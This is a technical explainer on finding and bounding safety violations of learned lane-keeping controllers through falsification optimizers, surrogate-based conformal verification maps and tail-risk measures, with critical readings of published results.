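### Four steps and an optimizer

In falsification, a program picks a starting state, simulates the closed loop from it and computes the robustness value of the run. An optimizer uses that value to propose the next starting state. The search repeats these steps until it finds a negative value or the simulation budget runs out.

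As an example, the linear controller from the first section has a damping ratio of about 0.7 at 15 m/s, and the requirement is that |e1| never exceed 0.85 m. If the car starts at e1 = 0.4 m and e2 = 0, it never moves further out, so the robustness value is 0.45 m. If it starts with its nose turned outwards by 0.05 radian, it swings out to 0.49 m and the value drops to 0.36 m. At 0.1 radian the value is 0.21 m. At 0.2 radian the car reaches 0.97 m and the value is −0.12 m, so the search stops because it has found a start that breaks the requirement.

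Here it was obvious which way to turn the nose. An optimizer has to work this out from the values alone, because a simulator usually doesn't report how the value would change if the start moved slightly. Two MATLAB toolboxes, Breach and S-TaLiRo, offer several optimizers that cope without this information. Song and colleagues used two from each:

- Global Nelder-Mead (Breach) samples the whole input range, then moves a small cluster of points downhill by replacing the worst point again and again.
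- CMA-ES (Breach) draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones.
- Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) changes the current input at random. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that raises the robustness value by Δ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The "temperature" T falls over time, so the search wanders early on and settles later.
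- SOAR (S-TaLiRo), short for stochastic optimization with adaptive restart, fits a statistical model to the values so far and uses it to decide where to start a new local search.

### Five lane keepers under attack

Song and colleagues ran these four optimizers against five lane keepers. One was an MPC controller from MathWorks, and the other four were networks trained with DDPG, PPO, SAC and A2C (advantage actor-critic, which reinforces actions that turn out better than a second network predicted). The requirement was the hard-safety pattern S1, with |e1| at most 0.85 m for 15 seconds. The benchmark's lane-keeping model takes the car's speed, the starting e1 and the starting e2 as inputs, but not the road.

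Before searching, they ran 100 random simulations of each controller. They write that they then searched for violations only in controllers that had never broken S1 in those runs. There was at least one exception, a steam-condenser controller that had already failed, but they list both the MPC and the learned lane keepers among the good performers in the random runs. Each optimizer had 30 trials per controller, with at most 300 simulations per trial.

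The table gives the number of trials that found a violation. The average number of simulations in those successful trials is in brackets.

| Controller | Global Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 30 (75.4) | 27 (47.8) | 24 (114.8) | 30 (30.8) |
| DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 30 (10.9) | 28 (16.6) | 29 (33.0) | 30 (7.1) |
| A2C | 30 (5.0) | 30 (7.5) | 29 (64.0) | 30 (5.2) |
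| SAC | 30 (54.0) | 28 (44.4) | 30 (25.1) | 30 (27.6) |

A controller can pass many random runs and still violate the requirement. The A2C controller passed 100, but two of the optimizers found a violation after about five simulations on average. These results are compatible, because even if 3% of all inputs led to a violation, 100 random runs would miss them all about 5% of the time. One plausible explanation is that the failures, like Tatari's, lie near the extremes of the input ranges, which random draws seldom reach and optimizers often test early.

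The MPC controller also violated the requirement, in 24 to 30 of the 30 trials. A violation is therefore not evidence that learning is at fault, and an engineer who finds one in a network should run the same search on the controller it replaces. However, every optimizer needed more simulations to find a violation for the MPC controller than for PPO, A2C or SAC.

Some starts make the requirement impossible for any controller to meet. In the worked search above, the failing start has the car moving outwards at 3 m/s. Tyres that can deliver 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a reasonable figure for a dry road, need 0.56 m to stop that motion, so the car would reach 0.96 m even with perfect steering. If the benchmark's input ranges contained many starts like this, the failures would be weak evidence about the controllers. The DDPG result makes that unlikely, because the DDPG controller would have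 failed from those starts too.

### A search that finds nothing

The 120 unsuccessful trials against the DDPG controller total 36,000 simulations. They show only that the controller met the requirement on the inputs the optimizers tried. If those inputs had been drawn independently at random, 36,000 simulations without a violation would put the share of inputs on which the controller fails below about 0.01%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply here because an optimizer chooses each input based on earlier results, and thousands of inputs may fall in a small part of the range.

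A search that finds no violations can be badly misleading, as Song and colleagues show with a fuel controller trained with PPO. Simulated annealing and SOAR found no violations in all 60 of their trials, a total of 18,000 simulations. Global Nelder-Mead found one in every trial, after about seven simulations on average. On the conventional fuel controller, only simulated annealing and SOAR found violations.

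They conclude that existing falsification tools fall short on learned controllers. The fuel controller results support this, but the DDPG lane keeper results don't, since the tools could have found no violations either because the controller was safe or because the search was inadequate.

More recent tools have the same problem. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly falsification competition, which has no lane-keeping benchmark. One of its requirements is that a car with an automatic gearbox stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. In the version with a fixed input format, random search and two of the tools found no violation in any of their ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. GLLMPro, which gets inputs from a large language model, found a violation on the first simulation in all ten of its runs.

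The language model had the names of the signals, and anyone who reads "throttle" and "speed" would try full throttle. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows that this breaks the requirement only narrowly. In the paper's version of the problem, full throttle throughout takes the car to a speed of 120.2 within the 20 seconds, while full throttle at only the first three of seven control points takes it to 119.6, which passes. The paper's language-model tool also receives the output signals and the time at which the robustness value was lowest. It needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 specifications, none of them for lane keeping. The benefit may be small for a lane keeper with two or three inputs, because an engineer can first test the combinations of extreme input values.

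Besides searching for counterexamples, the competition tool Part-X divides the input space into pieces and estimates how much of it violates the requirement, with a 95% confidence interval. These intervals also need careful reading. For one requirement on a line of five cars, Khandait and colleagues list an interval from zero to zero, although Part-X found a counterexample in all ten runs.

### Flat stretches and jumps

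The robustness value is a poor guide for the search where it is constant. In the worked search, starting at e1 = 0.4 m gives a value of exactly 0.45 for every starting yaw error from −0.1 to 0 radian, because the largest deviation occurs at time 0. An optimizer that tries two starts in this range can't determine from them which direction lowers the value. The value starts to fall only when the nose points outwards.

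The function also has kinks, because "always" takes the value at the worst moment of a run, and as the start changes, that moment can switch from the initial offset to a swing on the other side of the line. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the function's non-smooth, non-convex shape to these nested minima and maxima and to the complexity of the simulated system. Both causes also apply to a classical controller.

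Neural network controllers can make the robustness function harder to search. The DQN lane keeper from MathWorks steers in whole degrees, so two almost identical starts can lead to different steering choices. At 15 m/s, one extra degree for a single 0.1-second step turns the car by about 0.009 radian, which adds 0.14 m/s of sideways speed. The next choices then differ as well, and the robustness value can jump instead of changing smoothly. Networks with continuous outputs avoid these jumps, but ReLU units still create a kink wherever one of them switches on or off. The benchmark's results page, *RQ2*, attributes the failed searches partly to the choice of optimizer and partly to learned controllers producing more local minima and non-differentiable points. This explanation is plausible, but the success counts alone cannot confirm it.

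### Searching with a linear stand-in

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, replace the network during the search. Their tool, Synthify, fits a short program to the network's behaviour and looks for violations with that program in the loop. For a simple self-driving example, the program is a single line:

$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272$$

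where η is the car's heading relative to the road, d its distance from the centreline and δ the steering signal. The method works as follows:

1. Start with random coefficients, perturb them many times and shift them towards the versions whose outputs are closest to the network's.
2. Run simulated annealing on the closed loop with the linear program in place of the network.
3. When a run violates the requirement, repeat it with the real network.
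4. If the real network also violates it, report a counterexample. If it doesn't, use that input to adjust the coefficients and continue.

Because of the check in step 3, every reported counterexample applies to the real network, however crude the linear program is.

Synthify also splits a combined requirement into parts. For lane keeping, |d| < 0.9 becomes d < 0.9 and d > −0.9. In each round, it usually picks a part at random, and otherwise picks the part with the lowest robustness value so far. This keeps the search from repeatedly reporting the same easy violation.

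The lane keeper in their tests is a DDPG network with hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, and the requirement covers 300 time steps. They describe d as the distance to the cars in front, but an upper limit on that distance makes little sense, so d is presumably the lateral deviation. They compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, in ten repeats of 50 trials. Synthify found a violation in every trial, while PSY-TaLiRo found none. Given ten minutes instead of a fixed number of trials, Synthify found 159 violations on average and PSY-TaLiRo again found none. Synthify's average coverage of the two parts was 90%, so it found violations on both sides of the lane in eight of the ten repeats and on one side in the other two.

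This is the clearest lane-keeping case of a search missing violations that existed. Five hundred trials with a well-regarded tool would have left an engineer confident in a controller that had many of them. The DDPG controller in the benchmark of Song and colleagues may not break in the same way, since the network, the car model and the inputs all differ. But its clean record now looks less impressive, because nobody in that study tried a search of this kind.

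Shi and colleagues built the linear program mainly for speed. In the self-driving example, running the network took 79% of PSY-TaLiRo's time. Running the network does not take up most of the time for every lane keeper. Going by the times Song and colleagues report, a simulation took about 8.5 seconds with the MPC and 0.6 to 1.9 seconds with a network, presumably because the MPC must solve an optimization problem at each step.

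Speed also can't explain the higher success rate, because the number of trials was fixed. When Shi and colleagues removed the linear program, the success rate across their eight systems fell from 100% to 52%. Removing only the adjustment after false alarms lowered it to 87.5%. Removing the choice among parts left the success rate at 100% but cut coverage from 84% to 46%. So the linear program accounts for most of the gain, probably because a linear controller gives the optimizer a smoother function to descend, although these comparisons don't test that directly.

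*Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a different stand-in, summarizing the whole closed loop as a Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of states and probabilities of moving between them. It uses this model to direct the search towards suspicious regions. According to the project's results page, *rq3 falsification*, the method did best on 13 of 16 problems, and purely random search did worst. On a few problems, a simpler variant that explored at random before optimizing did better, possibly because the full method spent too long looking for suspicious regions.

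### Roads as inputs

A lane keeper that recovers well from its starting state on a straight road may still fail in a bend, so other work searches over roads. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a road by a list of segment angles and lengths, with a smooth curve through the resulting points. An evolutionary search combines roads by swapping their later segments and changes them by adjusting an angle, for example by 10 degrees.

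The pass criterion is usually simpler than the formulas in the previous section. In *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the simulation ends when the car leaves its lane or reaches the finish. A car that weaves the whole way but stays in its lane passes, so these tests don't check overshoot or settling time.

*PerturbationDrive* (2026) tests DAVE-2, a network that steers directly from camera images, by adding disturbances to those images. Each test combines a road, a type of disturbance and an intensity, and the search looks for combinations that cause large average and maximum cross-track errors (the lateral deviation e1). An evolutionary search needs a measure of how close disturbances are to each other, so a preliminary study ranked 49 types by how much they degraded the driving. It tested each type at five intensities on ten roads, for a total of 2,450 scenarios.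 The search itself uses up to 7,500 evaluations by default.

Such a failure may come from any part of the chain from camera to steering. If a blurred image sends the car out of its lane, the steering rule may still be sound. To test the rule alone, engineers have to feed it the true e1 and e2 on the same road.

Searches also have to exclude roads that no car could follow. With 8 m/s² of grip, a car travelling at 15 m/s cannot follow a bend with a radius below 28 m, and a search that is free to sharpen bends will find such roads quickly. Even among feasible roads, one weakness can produce hundreds of near-identical failures. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* therefore rewards tools for finding varied failures. It sorts failing roads by their sharpest bend, the number of directions they cover, the variation in steering and the car's average position in the lane. Dividing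 each of these four measures into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells, and the score depends on how many cells contain a failure.

### Retraining on the failures

A counterexample doesn't show what the network should have done, so *AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) computes a replacement control signal. It locates the stretch of the run that violates the requirement, then searches for a signal that begins at or before the start of that stretch. The replacement should make the robustness value as high as possible while staying close to what the network did. The program reruns the simulation with the network in control before and after the replacement, and repeats the process if another violation appears. It then adds the corrected states and commands to the training data and retrains the network.

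In the worked example, which starts from e1 = 0.4 m and e2 = 0.2 radian, the car is beyond 0.85 m from about 0.22 to 0.73 seconds, so any correction has to begin within the first 0.22 seconds. In the kinematic model, steering 15° back towards the line at once would keep the car within about 0.61 m of it. With realistic tyres, the earlier calculation showed that no correction keeps it within 0.85 m. Retraining the network on the kinematic answer would therefore teach it a manoeuvre that the real car cannot perform.

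Lyu and colleagues report that the method repaired critical safety problems in six industrial systems with learned controllers. Their approach assumes that the network's commands caused the violation, which is false for a hopeless start. Retraining also changes the network everywhere, so a repair at one corner can cause a new failure at another. The engineer has to rerun the full search on the retrained network with several optimizers, not just the one that found the original failure. Other methods guide the repair with reachable sets, which cover every start in a region.

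## Dividing the starting states into safe, unsafe and undecided regions

A counterexample proves that one start fails, but it leaves open how much of the initial region fails with it. Fan, Qin and Deshmukh (2020), in *Probabilistic Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Conformal Regression*, set out a method that answers this with a map. It divides the starting states into regions and labels each one safe, unsafe or undecided, with a stated probability behind the first two labels. A longer version of the preprint applies the method to MathWorks' DQN lane keeper, using 100 simulations per region and a 95% level:

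| Requirement | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_bounds: yaw error within 0.4 radian throughout | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| φ_settle: within 2.5 cm of the line from 2 s on | 77.23% | 21.97% | 0.80% |

The percentages are shares of the area of the initial region, which spans ±0.3 m in e1 and ±0.2 radians in e2. The journal version, *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024), reports the same figures.

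### From 100 runs to a label

The method fits a surrogate model, which predicts a run's robustness value from its starting state, and uses conformal inference to put an error margin around the predictions. For each region, the program does the following:

1. It draws 100 random starts from the region, simulates them and computes their robustness values ρ.
2. It splits the runs at random into two halves and fits the surrogate $\hat\mu$ to the first 50.
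3. For each of the other 50, the calibration runs, it computes the residual $|\rho-\hat\mu|$, the size of the prediction error. It sorts the residuals and takes the k-th smallest as the margin d, where $k=\lceil (50+1)\times 0.95\rceil = 49$.
4. It finds the lowest and highest predictions in the region, $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$.
5. If $v_{\min}-d$ is above zero, it labels the region safe. If $v_{\max}+d$ is below zero, it labels the region unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the region into pieces and starts again on each piece with new simulations, until the pieces reach a preset minimum size.

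The margin is valid for any network and any car model. The residual of a new random start from the same region and the 50 calibration residuals are 51 draws from the same distribution, so the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51. The chance that it is no larger than the 49th smallest calibration residual is 49/51, or 96.1%. The runs used for fitting could not serve as calibration runs, because a surrogate usually has smaller errors on the data it was fitted to.

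Suppose the surrogate predicts robustness values between 0.008 and 0.016 m in some region, and the margin d is 0.005 m. The interval then runs from 0.003 to 0.021 m, so the region is safe. If d were 0.010 m, the interval would run from −0.002 to 0.026 m, and the program would have to split the region. Splitting helps because the predictions vary less within a smaller piece, and because a simple surrogate usually fits a smaller piece better, which reduces d.

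The same margin d applies throughout a region, so a surrogate that fits badly in one corner widens the interval across the whole region. Qin and colleagues name two existing techniques that would let the margin vary with the starting state, quantile regression and locally weighted conformal inference, but leave both for later work.

### Where to cut

The simplest way to split a region is to pick e1 or e2 at random and halve the region along it. The alternative uses a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a prediction and its uncertainty, which is larger where the samples provide less information. The program finds the point with the most uncertainty and splits the region there along both e1 and e2, producing four new regions.

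Fan and colleagues compared the rules on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Random halving produced 457 regions and the uncertainty rule 364, about 20% fewer. A third rule, which cuts where the prediction minus its uncertainty is close to zero, did worse than random halving, with 481 regions, and the journal version omits it.

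The uncertainty rule probably saves more than 20% of the simulations. Each four-way cut replaces one region with four, so 121 cuts of a single starting region would leave 1 + 3 × 121 = 364 regions. The figure of 364 is therefore consistent with a count of final regions only. If 457 is also a count of final regions, halving simulated 913 regions in all, including those it later cut, compared with 485 for the uncertainty rule.

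The safe share of the mountain car's starting states was 89.01% with halving, 89.23% with the third rule and 88.72% with the uncertainty rule. The car and the starting states were the same each time, so the half-point spread comes from the random samples and where the cuts were placed. The decimals in 77.23% are probably not reliable either.

The Gaussian process surrogates in these studies are simple. A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two starts should be related. Fan and colleagues used a dot product plus noise, which makes the prediction a plane over e1 and e2. A plane has its highest and lowest values over a rectangle at the corners, so the program can find them exactly. But the robustness value for settling typically peaks along a ridge near the middle of the initial region and falls off on either side. A single plane fits that shape badly, so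 the method has to cut the region until each piece lies mostly on one side of the ridge.

The kernel also affects the rule for cutting a region. When the kernel fits a plane, the uncertainty is always greatest at a corner of the region. A cut there would not divide the region, so the program needs another rule to keep the cut inside it.

Dividing the starting states is easy with only two starting values. Adding speed and road curvature would bring the number of parameters to four, and each cut through a point would then create 16 new regions, each needing 100 simulations.

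### Reading the lane keeper's map

The limit in φ_bounds is twice the largest starting yaw error, so a safe label for the whole region is unsurprising and weak evidence that the controller steers well.

The settling map is more informative, but its unsafe share needs a correction because Fan and colleagues treated the smallest cells, about 0.01 m by 0.01 radian, differently from larger regions. The program marked one of these cells unsafe if it found a single failing start inside, and undecided only if it found none. A cell in which 2% of the starts fail can therefore count as unsafe, while a larger region counts as unsafe only if the method predicts failure for at least 95% of its starts.

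This rule is cautious, but it moves area from undecided to unsafe. If the unsafe area has two borders, each as long as the e1 range, they pass through at least 120 of the 2,400 smallest cells, or 5% of the region. The rule alone may account for a few of the 22 percentage points.

A linear controller gives an idea of where to expect settling failures. In the linear car model, the controller from the earlier worked response (damping ratio 0.6, natural frequency 2.5 per second) meets φ_settle from only about 43% of the same initial region. From a start on the line, it passes if the yaw error is within about ±0.09 radian. From 0.3 m to the left, it passes if the car points up to 0.14 radian towards the line or up to 0.02 radian away from it. It therefore fails at large yaw errors, especially when the car is off-centre and heading further out. The offset matters less than the yaw error because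 at 15 m/s a yaw error of 0.2 radian carries the car 0.3 m sideways in a tenth of a second.

The DQN's failures need not follow this pattern, but MathWorks' demonstration run is consistent with it. The car starts 0.4 m to the right of the centreline, angled 0.2 radians towards it. This is slightly outside the tested range of e1 and at the edge of the range of e2. The car reaches the centreline after about 0.13 s, when the controller has had time for only two steering commands, and overshoots. MathWorks describes it as following the centreline after about 2.5 s, half a second too late to satisfy φ_settle.

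The linear comparison also shows that the safe share is sensitive to the controller's speed of response. With a damping ratio of 0.7 and a natural frequency of 3 per second, the linear controller meets the requirement from every starting state in the region, though only barely at the two worst corners. A modest increase in speed is enough to raise its safe share from 43% to 100%, so a network with a safe share of 77% could be only slightly too slow.

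### What the 95% refers to

"Safe" means that a start drawn at random from the safe region should pass with at least 95% probability, so up to 5% of that region's area may fail without contradicting the label. For φ_settle, that 5% is 3.9% of the initial region, or the area of more than 90 of the smallest cells, and the failing starts could all lie in one patch.

A region labelled safe can contain a start that failed in one of the program's own runs. The margin is the second largest of the 50 residuals, so one calibration run can differ from its prediction by any amount without changing the label. A failure among the 50 fitting runs doesn't rule out the label either, because the surrogate need not pass through the points it was fitted to. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the fitting runs can also miss rare unsafe starts, which makes $v_{\min}$ too optimistic. Withholding the safe label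 from any region with an observed failure would require no extra runs and would catch some of these cases.

The 95% is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the draw of the calibration runs. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey of these methods, call this marginal coverage. An engineer has only one set of calibration runs, and the margin from that set may be too small. If the robustness values vary continuously, the true coverage after a given draw follows a beta distribution, which for 50 calibration runs at the 95% level is Beta(49, 2). Its mean is 96.1%, but

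$$P(\text{coverage}<0.95)=0.95^{50}+50\times 0.05\times 0.95^{49}\approx 0.28 .$$

In about 28% of draws, the interval around the prediction contains the true robustness value less than 95% of the time, and in about 3% of draws, less than 90% of the time. Low coverage doesn't always make a safe label wrong, because the label uses the lowest prediction in the region and most starting states lie somewhat above that minimum.

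Lindemann and colleagues describe corrected margins for engineers who want a guarantee about the draw they actually have. The simplest takes the residual at the level

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2K}}$$

where δ is the permitted miss rate, β the permitted chance of a bad draw and K the number of calibration runs. With δ and β both at 5% and K = 50, the level is 1.12. No residual lies above the 100% mark, so the correction gives no finite margin, and it needs more than 600 calibration runs before it does. The beta distribution is far less wasteful. The largest of 59 residuals gives at least 95% coverage in 95% of draws, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Even with the existing 50 runs, using the largest residual in place of the second largest would cut the share of bad draws from 28% to 8%.

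### How few simulations are enough

The guarantee holds with any number of simulations only if the interval may be infinitely wide. Qin and colleagues present the lack of a minimum number as an advantage, because a poor surrogate merely widens the interval. But by the formula in Lindemann and colleagues, a finite margin at the 95% level needs at least 19 calibration runs, which means 38 simulations when half are used for fitting.

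The lane-keeping study is well above that limit, but another case in the same paper, a model of an artificial pancreas, is below it. Fan and colleagues used 10 simulations per region for this model, which leaves five for calibration. The rank formula then gives the sixth smallest of five residuals, which does not exist. Even the largest of the five would cover a new run with a probability of only 5/6, or 83%. For a patient who eats five meals a day, the method labelled the whole parameter space safe at 95%, but 6.6% of the space was unsafe in a dense sample that Fan and colleagues list as ground truth. For four meals a day, the unsafe share was 4.7%, just inside the permitted 5%.

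For a pass-or-fail verdict, counting failed runs would often work better than fitting a surrogate. If all 100 runs from a region fixed in advance pass, then with 95% confidence at most 3% of its starts fail. This limit is tighter than 5%, and it applies to the sample in hand. Qin and colleagues concede that statistical model checking may need fewer simulations for such a verdict, but they point out that it typically does not divide up the parameter space. The surrogate also predicts by how much a start will pass, which an engineer needs to see how close a region is to failing.

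Fitting the surrogate takes only about 0.035 seconds for 100 runs. The simulations take up most of the time.

### What repeated cutting does to the guarantee

Fan and colleagues also claim that a starting state picked at random from all the safe regions together passes with a probability of at least 95%. They get this by averaging the guarantees of the individual regions, which would be sound if each region had a 95% guarantee given that it was labelled safe. But the theorem behind the margin doesn't provide that guarantee, because it covers all possible draws, including those that would give the region a different label, while the safe regions are only those whose draws came out favourably.

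Suppose 10% of the starting states in a region fail, all in one patch that the surrogate misses. The program can label the region safe only if at most one of the 50 calibration runs starts in that patch, which has a probability of about 3%. A region mislabelled this way has a true pass rate of 90%. If an initial region consisted entirely of such pieces, a few would be labelled safe, and the claim about their union would be false.

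When most of the area really is safe, the possible failure rate within the part labelled safe is only slightly higher than the rate for the whole area. If the regions had been fixed in advance, at most 5% of the total area, on average over draws, could be labelled safe and still fail. With 77% of the area labelled safe, that would be about 6.5% of the part labelled safe instead of 5%.

The program chooses the regions as it runs. Whenever it can't decide whether a region is safe, it cuts the region up and tests the pieces, so a failing start has several chances to be labelled safe because of a favourable random draw. If each cut roughly halves both sides, a start can go through seven tests between the full region and a cell of about 0.01 m. Adding up the errors permitted in those tests gives a worst case in which 35% of the total area is wrongly labelled safe. The real figure is probably far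 lower, since most failing starts should lie among other failing starts, where a false safe label is very unlikely. Even so, the proof does not establish the 95% figure for the union.

Qin and colleagues suggest saving time by reusing a region's simulations after cutting it into pieces, although their prototype does not do this. Reusing them would weaken the argument further, because the program cuts the region based on their results, so they are no longer an ordinary random sample for the pieces.

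A final test on new simulations would fix the claim. Once the map is finished, the engineer samples new starting states from the whole safe area and counts failures. If all 59 runs pass, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of that area passes. If all 299 runs pass, we can say with the same confidence that at least 99% does. A map with hundreds of regions has already used tens of thousands of simulations, so the extra computation is negligible.

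Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, include such a final test in a method for drone racing. A learned policy has to overtake an opponent safely, and the program determines from which states to trust it. It first computes a cautious safe set offline, using pairs of nearby starts to estimate how far their paths drift apart. During flight it then tries to extend that set:

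1. It centres a ball of states on the nearest point of the safe set's border.
2. It simulates 158 random starts from the ball.
3. If any fail, it shrinks the ball until the failure closest to the centre lies on its edge, and draws a new batch.
4. If none fail, it accepts the ball.

The number 158 comes from scenario optimization, a theory that bounds how often a new case will violate a condition that held in all sampled cases. With 99.9% confidence, at most 10% of the starting states in an accepted ball fail. Unlike the lane keeper's safe label, this bound applies to the sample actually drawn, and the program accepts a ball only if its last batch contains no observed failures. If the ball were fixed before sampling, simple counting would lower the limit to 4.3%.

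Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee here too. Smith and colleagues treat the earlier batches as construction and only the last as verification, and they leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. A rough correction is easy, because ten attempts at 99.9% confidence each still give at least 99% confidence overall. Speed is a greater obstacle to using the method inside a controller, since the full calculation took 126 milliseconds on average and the drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. This deadline doesn't apply to engineers who check a lane-keeping controller before it drives.

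*QuantiVA: Quantitative Verification of Autonomous Driving* applies the same kind of division to whole driving systems. It fits a surrogate model to a system's behaviour in a simulated traffic scenario. Guided by methods from explainable AI, it then divides the scenario's parameter space into safe regions, whose guarantees differ in strength, and unsafe regions with confirmed counterexamples. Reporting a separate guarantee level for each region is better than reporting a single 95% level, because a region deep inside the safe area can support a much stronger claim than one at its border.

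### Why settling fails where the yaw bound holds

This is partly because φ_bounds is much easier to satisfy than φ_settle. The DQN itself may also contribute in at least three ways, but the lane-keeping study does not test any of them.

Because the DQN steers in whole degrees, the car has to weave through the example's gentle bend. In the kinematic model, the best pattern is to steer one degree for a tenth of a second, then straight for about half a second, and repeat. This moves the car about 5 mm to either side, a fifth of the permitted 25 mm. Coarse steering alone should therefore not break the requirement unless the network switches between angles much less efficiently.

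**Steady-state error.** The DQN's reward subtracts squared errors, and the square of a small error is tiny. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, measured the effect on a simulated lane change at 30 m/s. They trained DDPG controllers with different rewards:

| Reward | Remaining distance from the lane centre |
|---|---|
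| Squared errors | 23 mm |
| Absolute errors | 0.055 mm |
| Squared errors plus accumulated late error | 0.18 mm |
| Squared errors plus accumulated error, weighted towards the end | 0.49 mm |

Wang and colleagues prefer to add the accumulated error because the absolute-error reward caused larger jumps in the steering. A large remaining error is not optimal under the squared reward. A numerical optimizer using that reward ended within 0.0024 mm of the centre and scored −3.80, compared with −3.81 for the network. By the reward formula, staying 23 mm off centre for all 150 steps lowers the total by less than 0.002, so removing that error during training would have improved the score very little.

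MathWorks' training settings allow the same fault. Training stops when one run reaches a total reward of −1. A car that stays 2.5 cm off the line for all 150 steps loses 150 × 10 × 0.025², or 0.94, and can still meet that condition. The run that ends training must also be an easy one, because a starting yaw error of 0.1 radian reduces the total reward by about 11 in the first step.

Steady-state error can hardly be the whole explanation, though. If the car always settled at the same distance from the line and that distance exceeded 2.5 cm, φ_settle would fail from every start, but 77% of the area was found safe. A smaller error could still contribute, because a car that settles 1.5 cm to one side needs only 1 cm of remaining swing in that direction to reach the edge of the band. The settling position might also depend on the start, because the DQN's inputs include the accumulated errors,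 which partly reflect how the run began.

MathWorks started the DQN's training runs from yaw errors within ±0.1 radian, and Fan and colleagues tested starts up to ±0.2. Half of the tested area is therefore outside the training range for e2, though all the tested offsets are within their training range. Even if every unsafe and undecided start were in that outer half, more than half of it would still be safe. Training runs that began within the range may also have reached larger yaw errors. Large yaw errors are harder for any controller, as the linear example showed, so failures at the edges of the map would not by themselves show that training was the cause.

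A second MathWorks example, *Train PPO Agent with Curriculum Learning for a Lane Keeping Application*, uses the same car with continuous steering. Its PPO network settles after about 2 seconds from e1 = 0.2 m and e2 = −0.1 radian. This doesn't isolate the effect of steering in steps, because the PPO network can also steer up to 60°, has different inputs, starts inside its training range and receives a bonus for a small lateral error. It also receives a penalty of 300 for straying more than a metre from the line. The DQN's reward has no such penalty, but every step reduces the total reward and leaving that band ends the run. A network could therefore learn to leave the band when doing so loses less reward than a difficult recovery.

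A few reruns would separate these explanations. If moving the deadline from 2 to 4 seconds made the unsafe area disappear, the cause would be slow recovery. If the area remained, the car would be settling too far from the line. Retraining with starts up to ±0.2 radian would test the effect of the training range, and retraining with half-degree steering steps would test the effect of the coarse steering. Each change would need several networks trained with different random seeds, because Tatari's five SAC networks differed in whether they kept the car near the line when it started from the corners.

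## Estimating how badly a controller may miss its requirement

Risk measures use the robustness values of many runs to summarize how badly a controller fails, which the labels "safe" and "unsafe" don't show. They also work when noise makes runs from the same start turn out differently.

### Two measures of the bad tail

Let the cost of a run be Z = −ρ, the negative of its robustness value, so that a positive cost is a violation. The value-at-risk at level β is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β:

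$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z)=\inf\{\alpha : P(Z\le\alpha)\ge\beta\}.$$

A VaR₀.₉₅ of −0.2 m means that at least 95% of runs meet the requirement with 0.2 m or more to spare. If VaR₀.₉₅ is positive, more than 5% of runs violate the requirement.

The conditional value-at-risk also takes into account what happens beyond that point:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\inf_\alpha\Big(\alpha+\frac{E[\max(Z-\alpha,0)]}{1-\beta}\Big).$$

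If the costs vary continuously, CVaR_β is the average cost of the worst 1 − β share of runs. Suppose 95 of 100 runs pass with 0.2 m to spare and the other five fail. VaR₀.₉₅ is −0.2 m whether those five miss by 0.01 m or by 3 m. CVaR₀.₉₅ is 0.01 m in the first case and 3 m in the second.

### Four lane keepers on a double left turn

*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang et al., 2022) compares four neural lane keepers in the driving simulator CARLA at 20 km/h. Two of the networks imitate CARLA's built-in controller. The "full" one receives e1, e2, the speed, the internal state of the speed controller and the rate at which the road turns, while the "partial" one receives only e1, e2 and the turning rate. The other two each rely on a control barrier function, which is positive on safe states and must be kept from turning negative by the controller.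 These functions were learned from the built-in controller's driving. One barrier controller receives the full state, and the other estimates e1 from a dashboard camera.

Each controller drove 1,000 runs from random starts with e1 within ±1 m and e2 within ±0.4 radian, with random noise on the steering. The five specifications are:

- φ₁, whole run: $\mathbf G_{[0,\infty)}(|e_1|\le 2.25)$
- φ₂, steady state: $\mathbf G_{[10,\infty)}(|e_1|\le 2.25)$
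- φ₃, transient: $\mathbf F_{[0,5]}\mathbf G_{[0,5]}(|e_1|\le 1.25)$
- φ₄, responsiveness: $\mathbf G_{[10,\infty)}\big(|e_1|\ge 1.25\rightarrow \mathbf F_{[0,5]}\mathbf G_{[0,5]}(|e_1|\le 1.25)\big)$
- φ₅, orientation: whenever the car is 1.25 m or more from the line, it must within 2 s stop pointing away from the line, and keep to that for 1 s.

The share of runs that met each one was:

| | Imitation, full | Imitation, partial | Barrier, full | Barrier, camera |
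|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 97.5% | 0.5% | 86.3% | 36.4% |
| φ₂ | 97.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 37.7% |
| φ₃ | 100% | 42% | 99.8% | 83% |
| φ₄ | 70.3% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |
| φ₅ | 100% | 24.7% | 100% | 50.3% |

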